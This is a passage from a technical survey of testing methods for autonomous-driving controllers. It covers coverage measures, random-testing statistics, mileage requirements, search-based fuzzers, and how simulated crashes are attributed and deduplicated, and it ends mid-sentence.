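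Removing the unreachable region keeps irrelevant differences out of the count. For a car moving at 5 metres per second, a parked van 200 metres away should not make a familiar situation count as new. But a neural network may react to things that should not matter. LMDrive, for example, stopped merging ahead of an approaching car when the researchers added a second car behind it. If the second car is outside the reachable region, PhysCov counts the two situations as one, even though the controller treats them differently.

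Hildebrandt and colleagues tested PhysCov with two autonomous vehicles in two simulators and found a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) measured how much of the space of possible tests a suite covers and how varied its tests are. They report that these measures correlate strongly with the number of bugs found in simulated driving.

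This is better evidence than researchers had a few years earlier. According to *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), hardly any experiments had checked whether tests chosen to cover situations find faults. But Chen and colleagues' warning about neuron coverage applies here too. A correlation between coverage and crashes is informative only when the suites are the same size, because a larger suite usually has both higher coverage and more crashes.

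As with the falling pole, failures can raise coverage, because a car that drives straight at an obstacle produces sensor readings that never occur when a car avoids obstacles.

### Scene graphs

PhysCov's descriptions are hard to put into words. A scene graph is easier to read: it lists the objects around the ego vehicle and links them by relations such as "in the same lane", "to the left of" or "near". A merge might produce the following graph:

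- the ego vehicle is in the side road;
- a car is in the main road;
- the car is to the left of the ego vehicle;
- the car is near the ego vehicle.

Two camera images count as the same situation if they have the same graph, even when their pixels are very different. Coverage is either the number of different graphs in a set of images or the share of situations in a written test specification that have occurred at least once. If a specification calls for a cyclist on the right at a junction, the tester can look for a graph with exactly these objects and relations.

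In a simulation study of camera-based vehicles, researchers at the University of Virginia found that scene graphs were better than existing techniques at separating the classes of images that cause failures. This makes them a good way to describe what a test suite contains, but the finding does not show that adding tests with new scene graphs will reveal more failures than adding the same number of random tests.

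The grouping also depends on what the graph includes. In *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues present a tool that builds scene graphs in CARLA and lets the user adjust how precise they are. If "near" means closer than 10 metres, cars at 5 and 7.5 metres produce the same graph. If the graph leaves out colour, a white truck and a red one also produce the same graph, although a network may recognise only one of them.

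### Looking for new behaviour

Another option is to group tests by what the ego vehicle did. BehAVExplor, a 2023 tool by Cheng, Zhou and Xie, extracts features of how the ego vehicle's recorded motion changes over time. It then groups similar stretches of driving, and these groups might correspond to cruising, braking behind another car or waiting at a line. If a run produces a new kind of behaviour, BehAVExplor keeps the test case and alters it to make more.

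New behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, so BehAVExplor also accounts for how close each run came to a violation. In tests of Apollo, it found a wider variety of violations than earlier tools. Variety matters because a search for accidents alone can keep finding the same one, as DoppelTest did. But Apollo is a modular system, so the result is weak evidence about end-to-end networks.

Behaviour coverage depends on the controller as well as on the tests. Transfuser never changed lanes in Li and colleagues' tests, so even a varied set of lane-change tests would add little behaviour coverage. A controller that swerves for no reason would reach high coverage in a few ordinary tests. The measure is therefore more useful for choosing the next test for one controller than for comparing two controllers.

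Researchers have also measured coverage of the decisions inside a driving system. Conventional planners choose between paths using hand-written settings, such as how strongly to penalise hard braking. *SCOUT* (2025) describes parameter coverage, which checks whether the tests have exercised the variables that matter for such decisions. An end-to-end network has no such settings, so the method could cover at most the hand-written parts around it.

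### Steering a system into unfamiliar states

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, measure coverage over the states a system passes through and choose inputs that lead it to new ones. The user selects the quantities to measure, such as a car's position, and sets upper and lower limits for them. Each state then adds a bell-shaped curve centred on its value. The coverage score is the area under the highest curve at every point:

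score = ∫ max over all states y of N(P(y), σ²)(b) db

P(y) is the selected quantity for state y, N is a normal distribution, σ is its width, and b takes all values between the limits.

The score counts states, but similar states add less to it than distinct ones. In an example with limits of 0 and 100, states at 20 and 60 score 2.0 because they are far apart. Adding a third state at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps heavily with the one at 20.

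Coverage Explorer first runs the system with random inputs and removes near-duplicate runs. It fits a linear model to the rest, picks a target state in a region with little coverage, and uses the model to calculate inputs that should take the system there. The new runs improve the model, and the cycle repeats. Once the model is ready, the tool generates test cases in the same way.

One of the three systems in the experiments had a neural controller, a set of networks based on ACAS Xu, which prevents collisions between unmanned aircraft. The networks receive the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft, among other things, and output either no action or a weak or strong turn to either side. If the other aircraft stays out of the way, the networks output no action and the controlled aircraft flies straight. Coverage Explorer therefore steered the other aircraft to different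 positions to make the networks output turns.

| System | Coverage Explorer | Random inputs | Falsification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,450 | 300 | 10 |
| ACAS Xu (neural) | 5,500 | 2,300 | 64 |
| Automatic transmission | 490 | 190 | 360 |

The scores are averages of ten repetitions. All the methods ran the same number of test cases on each system, but Coverage Explorer also needed earlier simulations to fit its model.

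The low scores for falsification are not surprising, because the requirement for ACAS Xu, for example, concerned only the aircraft's position relative to its starting point, whereas Coverage Explorer was designed to raise the score used in the comparison. Sheikhi and Bak did not count collisions or other failures, so their results show that Coverage Explorer reaches more varied states but not that it finds more faults. MDPFuzz, a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, combines a similar search for unfamiliar states with a search for failures.

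The score also depends heavily on σ, which reflects the tester's view of how different two states have to be to count as distinct. The published example corresponds to a σ of about 3. The highest possible score would then be about 13.3, so the three states cover about 20% of the range. With a σ of 1, the same states would cover 7%, and with a σ of 10 they would cover 52%.

### Pedestrians with high coverage and few useful tests

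High coverage and useful tests can conflict, as *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, December 2025) illustrates. The study simulated a car on a straight, 99-metre two-lane road with one to five pedestrians on the pavements. It counted a test as "interesting" if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. This definition is close to that of a potentially safe test case, because it excludes pedestrians whom no driver could have avoided hitting.

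Franco-Vivo compared six kinds of pedestrian. Random pedestrians choose any available action, and constrained random pedestrians start crossing at a random moment. Proximity pedestrians cross when the car comes within a set distance. Election pedestrians do the same but first vote on which of them will cross. Q-learning pedestrians learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The sixth kind predicts the car's movement and plans a path that brings the pedestrian close to the car, with penalties for spending a long time on the road or constantly changing direction.

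Each combination of pedestrian type and number ran for 500 tests.

| Pedestrian | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians | Computing time, one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 0.7 ms |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% | 0.7 ms |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 38.6% | 2.8 ms |
| Election | 11.2% | 34.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 5.0 ms |
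| Planning | 14.1% | 37.0% | 10.3 ms |

The random pedestrians had by far the highest coverage of actions, and they covered many situations because they wandered about differently every time. Yet they produced the fewest interesting tests, so coverage would have been a poor basis for choosing a pedestrian. A single random pedestrian produced 19 interesting tests out of 500, compared with 80 for Q-learning.

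With few pedestrians, situation coverage fell as the pedestrians became better at making decisions. This was partly because the simulation stops a test as soon as it becomes interesting, so a pedestrian that quickly steps in front of the car has less time to produce new situations. With five pedestrians, the Q-learning and planning types covered more situations than simpler types did.

Q-learning produced about four times as many interesting tests as random choice but took about seven times as much computing time. Random pedestrians are therefore quite competitive in this simple simulation. In a simulator that generates camera images, the pedestrians' decisions would probably take only a small part of the total time, so the higher share of interesting tests would matter more.

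Franco-Vivo did not record whether the car passed the tests, because the study was about the pedestrians. An interesting test gives the car an opportunity to fail, but the car may still pass.

### How a suite with full coverage can miss a failure

All these measures depend on how the tester groups situations. The tester chooses the parameters and their values in combinatorial testing, the geometric description in PhysCov, the list of relations for scene graphs, and the width σ in Coverage Explorer. Coverage of 100% means that the tests have reached every group at least once, but the controller may still behave differently in situations within the same group. The measures also rely on a repeated test giving the same run, which often does not happen.

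In InterFuser's merge, for example, a tester could divide the gap to the arriving car into four 10-metre ranges and test the middle of each: 5, 15, 25 and 35 metres. The suite would cover all four ranges but record hardly any failures and miss the crashes at 7.5 metres.

A larger t would not solve this problem. The crash depends on only a few parameters, such as the starting speed and the gap, so a suite with t = 3 would include the right combination of ranges but test the wrong distance within the range.

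The tester could divide the 40 metres into 16 ranges of 2.5 metres, which would probably expose the failure, but every range has to occur with every value of the other parameters. Even if the other nine parameters keep their four values each, the suite needs at least 16 × 4 = 64 tests for pairs and 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 for t = 3. Using narrower ranges for several parameters would multiply these numbers further.

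Another option is to draw a new distance from the range for each test instead of always using the middle. If the dangerous band is 3 metres wide and the range is 10 metres, a single test with the right starting speed has a 30% chance of hitting the band. This adds no tests, but a suite built for pairs may contain only one such test.

Testers can also use earlier results to decide where to look more closely. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents GUARD, which fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model estimates the probability of failure for untested cases, and GUARD uses these estimates to divide the space of test cases into parts above and below a chosen probability. In the paper's experiments, GUARD did significantly better than existing approaches. But a Gaussian process usually assumes that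 similar test cases have similar results, so if the tests at 5 and 10 metres both pass, the model is unlikely to predict a crash at a distance between them.

The vehicle's behaviour is a better guide to the crashes here than the test verdicts. InterFuser waits at 5 metres and goes at 10. Li and colleagues add tests around such switches in behaviour, which would find the crashes between those two distances.

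## Random testing and the search for dangerous cases

In random testing, the tester decides how likely each speed, distance or route should be, and a program draws test cases with those probabilities. This requires no traffic rules or grouping of situations. Because the program draws the cases at random, the tester can calculate how likely the suite is to find a failure, and how rare failures probably are if it finds none.

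### The arithmetic of random tests

Suppose a randomly drawn test case makes the controller fail with probability p. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the controller fails one test in 1,000 on average, a suite of 1,000 tests has a 63% chance of finding a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 2,995 tests.

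The formula also gives an upper bound on p when no test fails. A controller that fails 1% of tests would pass 300 in a row less than 5% of the time, so if 300 tests all pass, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n passes without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes.

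This bound holds only for the distribution from which the program drew the tests. Suppose InterFuser crashes whenever the gap at a merge is between 6 and 9 metres. If the tester draws gaps evenly between 0 and 40 metres, 7.5% of the tests fail, and 39 tests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If the tester draws them evenly between 0 and 400 metres, as on a quieter road, only 0.75% fail, and a 95% chance of exposing the same fault takes 398 tests. A tester could correctly report a failure rate below 1% for the quiet road, but that figure would be far too low for dense traffic.

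The bound also assumes that the controller stays the same. After retraining, the earlier passes no longer count towards it.

Test suites built from rules or coverage don't provide such a bound. A covering array of 24 tests contains every pair of conditions, but the pairs don't occur with the same frequency as on the road. Even if all 24 tests pass, the tester cannot calculate how often the controller would fail in other situations.

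### How many miles are enough?

Driving on public roads is a form of random testing in which real traffic supplies the test cases. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, treat every mile as one test. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this.

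It takes much longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If h is the human death rate and r is the true rate of the autonomous cars, the required distance is approximately

n = r · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the trial will show the difference. If the cars are really 20% safer, the trial requires 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the autonomous cars about 99. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 518 years to cover that distance.

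*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. The formula gives that result if the 0.842 is left out, but a trial of that length would detect a real 20% improvement only about half the time. The paper also criticizes RAND's method for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That inaccuracy matters little when about 100 deaths are expected, and the 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the normal distribution.

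The driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on the claim:

| Claim about autonomous cars, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
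| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11.3 billion |
| Rate of reported injuries lower, if it is really 20% lower | 161 million |

The last row applies the same formula to the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's mileage is therefore large enough to demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries, but not a 20% reduction in deaths. Even if nobody had died in 200 million miles, confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human rate would be 89%, below the usual 95%.

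A fair comparison also needs figures for human drivers on the same kinds of road, because Waymo drives only in certain cities and the RAND figures cover the whole country. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo's miles are evidence about its complete system, in which a separate safety layer checks every path the driving model proposes. The record would not apply to the neural network alone, let alone to another company's controller. Waymo has also driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, which is more than 11.3 billion, but a statistical bound from those miles would apply to the simulated traffic, which deliberately includes rare events.

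All these calculations assume no prior knowledge about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without many safety precautions. The author instead asks how much the crash-free miles add to the existing evidence. This approach can reduce the distance required, but the result depends on the quality of that evidence.

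### Testing rare situations more often

Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to measure. The tester deliberately draws dangerous situations too often, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = (probability of the test case in real traffic) / (probability of the test case in the suite)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

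Suppose very close merges make up one in 10,000 real merges but half of a suite of 1,000 tests. Each failure in a close merge then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 close merges fail and all the ordinary ones pass, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000. Ordinary random testing would need 50,000 tests on average to find one failure.

The method works well only if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are. In this example, an ordinary merge has a weight of about 2, so a single failure in an ordinary merge would raise the estimate about a hundredfold. The tester also has to know how common close merges are in real traffic, and an error in that figure directly causes an error in the estimate.

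### Searching for near misses

Search methods use the result of each run to choose the next test. If three random tests come within 6, 2 and 0.5 metres of a collision, the search concentrates on the third. It changes a starting position or speed slightly, runs the new test and keeps it if the distance shrinks. Falsification works the same way, but uses the robustness value as the score instead of the distance.

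AV-Fuzzer (2020) is an early tool for finding situations that are dangerous for self-driving cars. It first looks for them with a genetic algorithm, then uses a local search to make small changes to the most dangerous ones. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) cites a result of 50 failures in 1,000 simulations for AV-Fuzzer. Because the search steers towards failures, this doesn't mean that the car would fail in 5% of situations on the road.

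Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, saves time by testing only the risky parts of a drive. It takes a simulated drive without a collision and finds the moments when another road user came close to the ego vehicle's path. It extracts about ten seconds around each moment and reruns these segments with small changes, such as a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

The researchers tried this on InterFuser and Transfuser, using up to four moments per drive and four changed versions of each. On InterFuser, Foresee produced an average of 94 collisions, compared with 33 for moments picked at random. On Transfuser, the figures were 28 and 21, a very small difference given how much the results varied. Foresee also missed many failures. A search that tried every second of the InterFuser drives found 233 collisions, but those experiments took about 43 days of computing.

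#### Changing the vehicles that matter

Many random changes have no effect, because they move a vehicle that the ego vehicle doesn't need to react to. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Causal-Fuzzer, which is designed to avoid such changes. It divides the area around the ego vehicle into 32 zones and records which zones contain a vehicle, what the ego vehicle does and whether a violation occurs. A statistical model estimates how strongly a vehicle in each zone influences the ego vehicle's actions and the violations. The tool then changes the most influential vehicles more often, but still makes purely random changes half the time so that it doesn't get stuck.

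Tang and colleagues tested Apollo, a modular system, in four traffic situations. Each method ran twice in each situation, for ten hours each time.

| Method | Violations per run | Different kinds of violation | Simulations before first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 5.6 | 79 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 | 93 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 | 72 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 | 32 |

Causal-Fuzzer found 13 times as many violations as random testing but only 2.3 times as many kinds. Most of the violations that random testing found differed from one another, while the search methods mostly found variations of the same few. Causal-Fuzzer's own model defines the kinds and also guides its search for new ones, so even the factor of 2.3 may overstate its advantage.

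AV-Fuzzer took longer than random testing to find its first violation, but it found almost five times as many violations in ten hours. A search helps most after it finds a failure, because it can then test variations of that failure. The average times to the first violation come from only eight runs per method. When failures are rare, the standard deviation of the number of tests before the first failure is about equal to the mean, so small differences between these averages are weak evidence that one method finds failures sooner.

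### Spreading tests out

A search also needs a score that distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) shows what happens when the score doesn't do this. The researchers tested four neural controllers, which balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive a car up a hill and make a humanoid robot walk. Each test case is a starting condition, such as the pole's angle and speed. They checked that even the hardest cases were solvable, so the failures they counted were not caused by impossible starting conditions.

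Their own method, Prior Random Testing, uses no score. It builds on adaptive random testing, an older method based on the idea that failures often cluster. If one test passes, similar tests will probably pass too, so the next test should be far from all the earlier ones. The usual procedure draws a set of random candidates and picks

the candidate whose distance to its nearest earlier test is largest

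For example, suppose a starting value can lie between 0 and 1, and the tester has already used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test uses 1, because it is 0.3 from the nearest used value, while 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, is only 0.2 away. When there are many values to set, finding the most distant point becomes impractical, so Prior Random Testing sets one value at a time, starting from the one with the largest gap.

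This procedure tends to test the ends of each range early. For the pole, the spacecraft and the humanoid, the most extreme starting conditions are also the hardest, so the researchers leave the order unchanged. The hill is hardest for a car that starts at rest near the bottom of the valley, in the middle of the range, so they reorder the values to test the middle early. The method doesn't use test results, so it can produce the whole suite before testing begins.

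Lin and colleagues first ran 100,000 random tests on each controller and found between 56 and 226 failures. The top row below shows the expected number of random tests before the first failure, calculated from these counts. The other rows show measured averages over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Pole | Spacecraft | Hill | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
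| Random, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

The last three methods rely largely on the controller's reward in each run. For the pole, every passing run earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide these methods towards a failure, and they took three to five times as many tests as random testing. For the spacecraft, some safe landings earn low rewards and can draw the search away from failures. On the hill, rewards do fall towards the failing region, and MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests.

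That result does not count the 2,000 passing runs used to prepare MDPFuzz. On this controller, 2,000 random tests alone would have a 67% chance of finding at least one failure.

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on the other three tasks. On the humanoid, it saved 41% of the 893 tests that random testing was expected to need. The measured saving was higher, at 58%, because the random baseline happened to need more tests than expected. The method's lead over CureFuzz and QD on that task was not statistically significant.

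Much of the advantage probably comes from knowing where to look. On the hill, the researchers aimed at the middle of the range, but the failures were to one side of it, and the method needed 444 tests. The comparison left out ordinary adaptive random testing, so it doesn't show how much spreading the tests out would achieve without this knowledge. In a merge, the hardest case is also somewhere inside the range of distances, and a tester would have to calculate it first, as Li and colleagues do.

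### Predicting failures without running the simulator

A driving simulator can take from tens of seconds to several minutes per test. To save time, testers can train a surrogate model, a fast program that predicts how a test will turn out. The search tries thousands of candidates on the surrogate and runs only the most promising ones in the simulator.

Earlier surrogates for reinforcement-learning controllers mostly predict a failure directly from the starting conditions. DreamTest, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, introduced in October 2026, predicts the whole run step by step. It learns from the log of the controller's own training, which records what the controller observed and did at each moment. For a new test case, the model predicts the controller's first action, the situation that follows, the next action and so on until the imagined run ends. It does this several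 times and averages the results:

failure score = average over imagined runs of Σ (chance that the run ends at this step × predicted failure at this step)

The researchers tested three neural controllers: one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, which steers from camera images. Each method could run only 50 tests in the simulator, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of new failures when each surrogate is paired with its best search algorithm and the predictions of ten trained models are averaged.

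| Controller | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 or fewer |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 or fewer |

The model's lead over the next-best surrogate is statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid. Predicting how the run unfolds helps most when the outcome depends on a long series of decisions. For DonkeyCar, the model became much worse at ranking failures above passes when it had to predict them directly from the starting conditions. For the humanoid, this change made almost no difference, probably because the starting posture largely determines whether the robot falls.

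The random result for DonkeyCar is surprisingly low. When the researchers reran tracks from the training log with the finished controller, it failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 random tests should find about six failures, but the reported figure is below one. The random tests therefore seem to have come from an easier set of tracks than the log. If so, the table makes DreamTest's advantage over random testing look larger than it is.

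The equal budget of 50 simulations also excludes training time. One DonkeyCar model takes about an hour to train, so a set of ten takes about ten hours. At 30 seconds per simulation, a tester could run 1,200 random tests in that time. The training time is easier to justify if the tester reuses the models for many searches, or if each test involves a physical robot.

#### When a search repeats old failures

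Many searches start from failures recorded during training and change them slightly. Xu and colleagues warn that such a search may return the failures it started with. In one DonkeyCar experiment, DreamTest combined with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures from 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the training log. The 3.8 new ones were very similar to one another. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 fresh candidates, it found 12.2 new failures with much more varied behaviour.

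An accurate surrogate may make this problem worse, because it identifies the area around a known failure so well that the genetic algorithm tends to stay there. In some cases, the same algorithm found more new failures with less accurate surrogates, perhaps because their errors moved the search elsewhere.

Old labels are another source of error, because a controller improves during training and may later pass a test it failed early on. When Xu and colleagues reran logged tests with the finished controllers, between 2% and 10% of the results changed. They therefore recommend checking against the finished controller and counting only failures not already in the log.

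### Attraction and repulsion

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, combine spread-out tests with a learned prediction of danger. Their tool, PtoP, published in July 2026, first uses the adaptive random rule to pick a test case far from the earlier ones. It then adjusts the starting positions of several nearby road users, which it treats as particles that move in small steps:

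step = attraction towards higher predicted danger + repulsion from the other particles

The attraction is determined by a small model that learns from earlier runs which positions lead to near misses. The repulsion keeps the road users from all gathering in the same dangerous place. Once the simulation starts, another method, KING, steers them closer to the ego vehicle.

Liang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting positions for tests of Apollo. All three use KING once the run has started. The researchers used four maps with 20 other road users, and repeated each set of 400 runs four times. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation, which could be a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light or stopping for no good reason.

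| Starting positions | Small town | Motorway | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.0% | 15.2% | 26.1% | 17.1% |
| Particles, from random test cases | 20.2% | 15.1% | 27.2% | 16.3% |
| Particles, from spread-out test cases (PtoP) | 23.1% | 18.3% | 30.1% | 19.8% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 27.68%. This figure comes from the small town, where PtoP reached 23.1% and another method, GARL, reached 18.1%, a difference of five percentage points. PtoP gained between two and four percentage points over random starting positions. The difference was clearly larger than chance variation between the four repetitions only on the motorway map.

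In the middle row, the particles alone did about as well as random positions, so they seem to achieve little by themselves. Results improved only when the test cases were spread out first. The researchers didn't test spread-out cases without the particles, so spreading them out may account for the entire gain.

None of the three driving systems in the study is an end-to-end neural network. In several of the published collisions, a cyclist suddenly moves into Apollo's lane, and it is unclear whether Apollo could have avoided the crash.

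## Which failures count

A tool can report hundreds of crashes without finding a fault in the controller. Another vehicle may have caused them, or most may repeat a crash the tool has already found. Passes can also mislead, because a car sometimes gets through a test without reacting to anything.

### Whose fault was the crash?

The DoppelTest paper compared the tool with a simple random method, which surrounded one car driven by Apollo with scripted vehicles that moved at constant speed and ignored traffic rules and other road users. In 240 hours, the random method produced 1,109 scenarios with a collision. Manual checks of every one showed that Apollo was never to blame. In 1,097, a scripted vehicle drove into the back of Apollo's car while it was waiting at a stop line or driving normally. In the other 12, a scripted vehicle broke a traffic rule. For example, Apollo stopped at a stop sign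 and moved off, and another car drove through its own stop sign into Apollo's path.

In the same time, DoppelTest found only 165 scenarios with a violation of any kind, but 123 revealed real bugs. Its share of real bugs is higher because copies of the autopilot drive all the vehicles, so when two vehicles collide, at least one copy is usually at fault. DoppelTest still uses scripted pedestrians, and 42 of its 125 collisions were false rejections in which a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way.

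In *DiaVio*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) examined the accidents from two search tools. They ran AV-Fuzzer on Apollo for 24 hours and got 192 accidents, 151 of which they attributed to scripted vehicles. DriveFuzz, run for 24 hours on a driving program that comes with CARLA, produced 19 accidents, 10 of them caused by scripted vehicles.

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a tool called TM-fuzzer, in which scripted vehicles were blamed for 10 of the 31 accidents DriveFuzz found (32%). The other study attributes 53% to scripted vehicles, but both samples are too small for a precise estimate.

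| Method | Accidents examined | Caused by scripted road users |
|---|---|---|
| Random, constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, 24-hour run | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| DriveFuzz, TM-fuzzer study | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| DoppelTest | 125 | 42 (34%) |

These shares depend on the controller as well as the test method. A careful controller causes few accidents, so other vehicles cause most of the accidents it has. A worse controller would cause more accidents in the same tests, which would reduce the scripted vehicles' share. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to end-to-end neural networks, although Li and colleagues also found unavoidable accidents when they tested such networks on the CARLA Leaderboard.

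#### Disagreements about blame

Two members of Lu's team spent three days deciding who had caused the 211 simulated accidents from AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz. To automate this, the researchers trained a language model on thousands of US accident reports. Their tool, DiaVio, turns each simulated crash into a structured description of the road, the weather, and the vehicles' movements, which the model uses to identify the vehicle responsible. DiaVio took two hours to process all 211 accidents.

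DiaVio classified 63 accidents as the ego vehicle's fault. These included all 50 for which the human judges blamed the ego vehicle, so it missed no real failures. In the other 13, a scripted vehicle overtook the ego vehicle and cut in closely, and the ego vehicle hit it from behind. The judges blamed the vehicle that cut in, while DiaVio classified the crash as an ordinary rear-end collision. AV-Fuzzer therefore found 41 real failures by the judges' count and 54 by DiaVio's.

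It would also help to know whether the ego vehicle could have avoided these crashes. A tester could estimate this from the gap, the two speeds and the ego vehicle's braking distance, as in the calculation of potentially safe test cases. A controller that had room to brake and didn't has a fault worth fixing, even if a court would blame the other driver.

Better scripted vehicles could prevent some of these disputes. In *AdvFuzz* (2024), the same team criticises earlier tools for using scripted vehicles that don't interact with the ego vehicle. They instead use adversarial vehicles to find more violations that the ego vehicle causes. These vehicles must challenge the controller but still leave it a safe response, which Li and colleagues consider as hard as designing a safe autopilot. They cite a study of scripted vehicles trained by reinforcement learning, in which 5.9% to 36.7% of the accidents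 were still not the ego vehicle's fault.

### Counting the same crash many times

In the analysis of DoppelTest mentioned at the start, 330 scenarios contained 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The cost per accident looks low:

330 / 52 ≈ 6.3 simulations per accident

The cost per distinct accident is 13 times as high:

330 / 4 = 82.5 simulations per distinct accident

A search produces duplicates because its score rewards them. Once it has found a crash, the easiest way to find another is to make a small change that doesn't affect the outcome, such as moving a parked car. Comparisons that count every crash therefore exaggerate the advantage of a more aggressive search. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compares its own search with an earlier tool, Legend. On average, the new search found 178 collisions of 13 types per run and needed 9 steps per collision, while Legend found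 110 collisions of 11 types and needed 15. The new search therefore needed 40% fewer steps per collision, but only 18% fewer per type (about 123, compared with 150 for Legend).

#### What makes two crashes different?

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies crashes by the moment of impact. It uses eight points of impact on the vehicle, 11 ranges of relative speed and 11 ranges of angle:

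8 × 11 × 11 = 968 possible types

Two crashes are duplicates if they match on all three. The paper uses this measure to compare its own tool, EVITA, with DoppelTest. Both tools fill the road with autopilots, but EVITA rewards test cases in which the cars affect one another's plans in many different ways. On Apollo, DoppelTest found 30 collisions of four types, and EVITA found 53 of 14 types.

Most speed ranges are 10 km/h wide, so two otherwise identical crashes at 19 and 21 km/h count as different types. The 14 types may therefore come from far fewer faults. According to the paper, all the collisions fell into the same group of impact angles and resulted from failed overtaking, so EVITA may have found variations of a single weakness.

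*scenoRITA* (2021) avoids fixed ranges by using a clustering algorithm to group similar crashes, based on eight features of each collision at the first moment of contact. This removes the arbitrary line at 20 km/h, but someone still has to choose the features and decide how similar two crashes must be to be grouped together.

An engineer usually wants to know how many things need fixing, which requires grouping failures by cause. DoppelTest's developers did this by hand for their 123 real failures and found eight types of bug. In 41 cases, Apollo failed to react when another road user changed direction. In 33, it slowed almost to a standstill at a stop sign but never fully stopped. Lu's team also looked for common patterns in the 211 accidents from AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz. They describe only three common types that were the ego vehicle's fault: failing to brake for a vehicle that was slowing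 down, changing lanes in front of a vehicle approaching from behind, and hitting a vehicle that had stopped slightly past the stop line.

Measures based on the impact can also hide faults. A controller may cause one crash because it fails to detect a car and another because it detects the car but misestimates its speed. If both crashes have the same point of impact, speed and angle, they count as one type, although the two faults need different repairs.

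Grouping failures by cause is harder for a neural network than for a conventional program. In a conventional program, an engineer can correct a faulty line and rerun the failed tests. The failures that disappear probably had the same cause. Retraining a network can change its behaviour everywhere, so the failures that disappear may have had unrelated causes.

Researchers who report large totals of "unique" failures need to explain how they measure uniqueness. *Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,818 unique violations after a filter that removes 74% of duplicates. This figure is useful for comparing tools that use the same filter, but the violations are unlikely to come from 1,818 separate defects.

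### Passes that prove nothing

Consider again a merge in which both cars drive at the same constant speed and can collide only if their starting distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. A tester draws both distances evenly between 0 and 100 metres. The chance that they differ by 10 metres or less is

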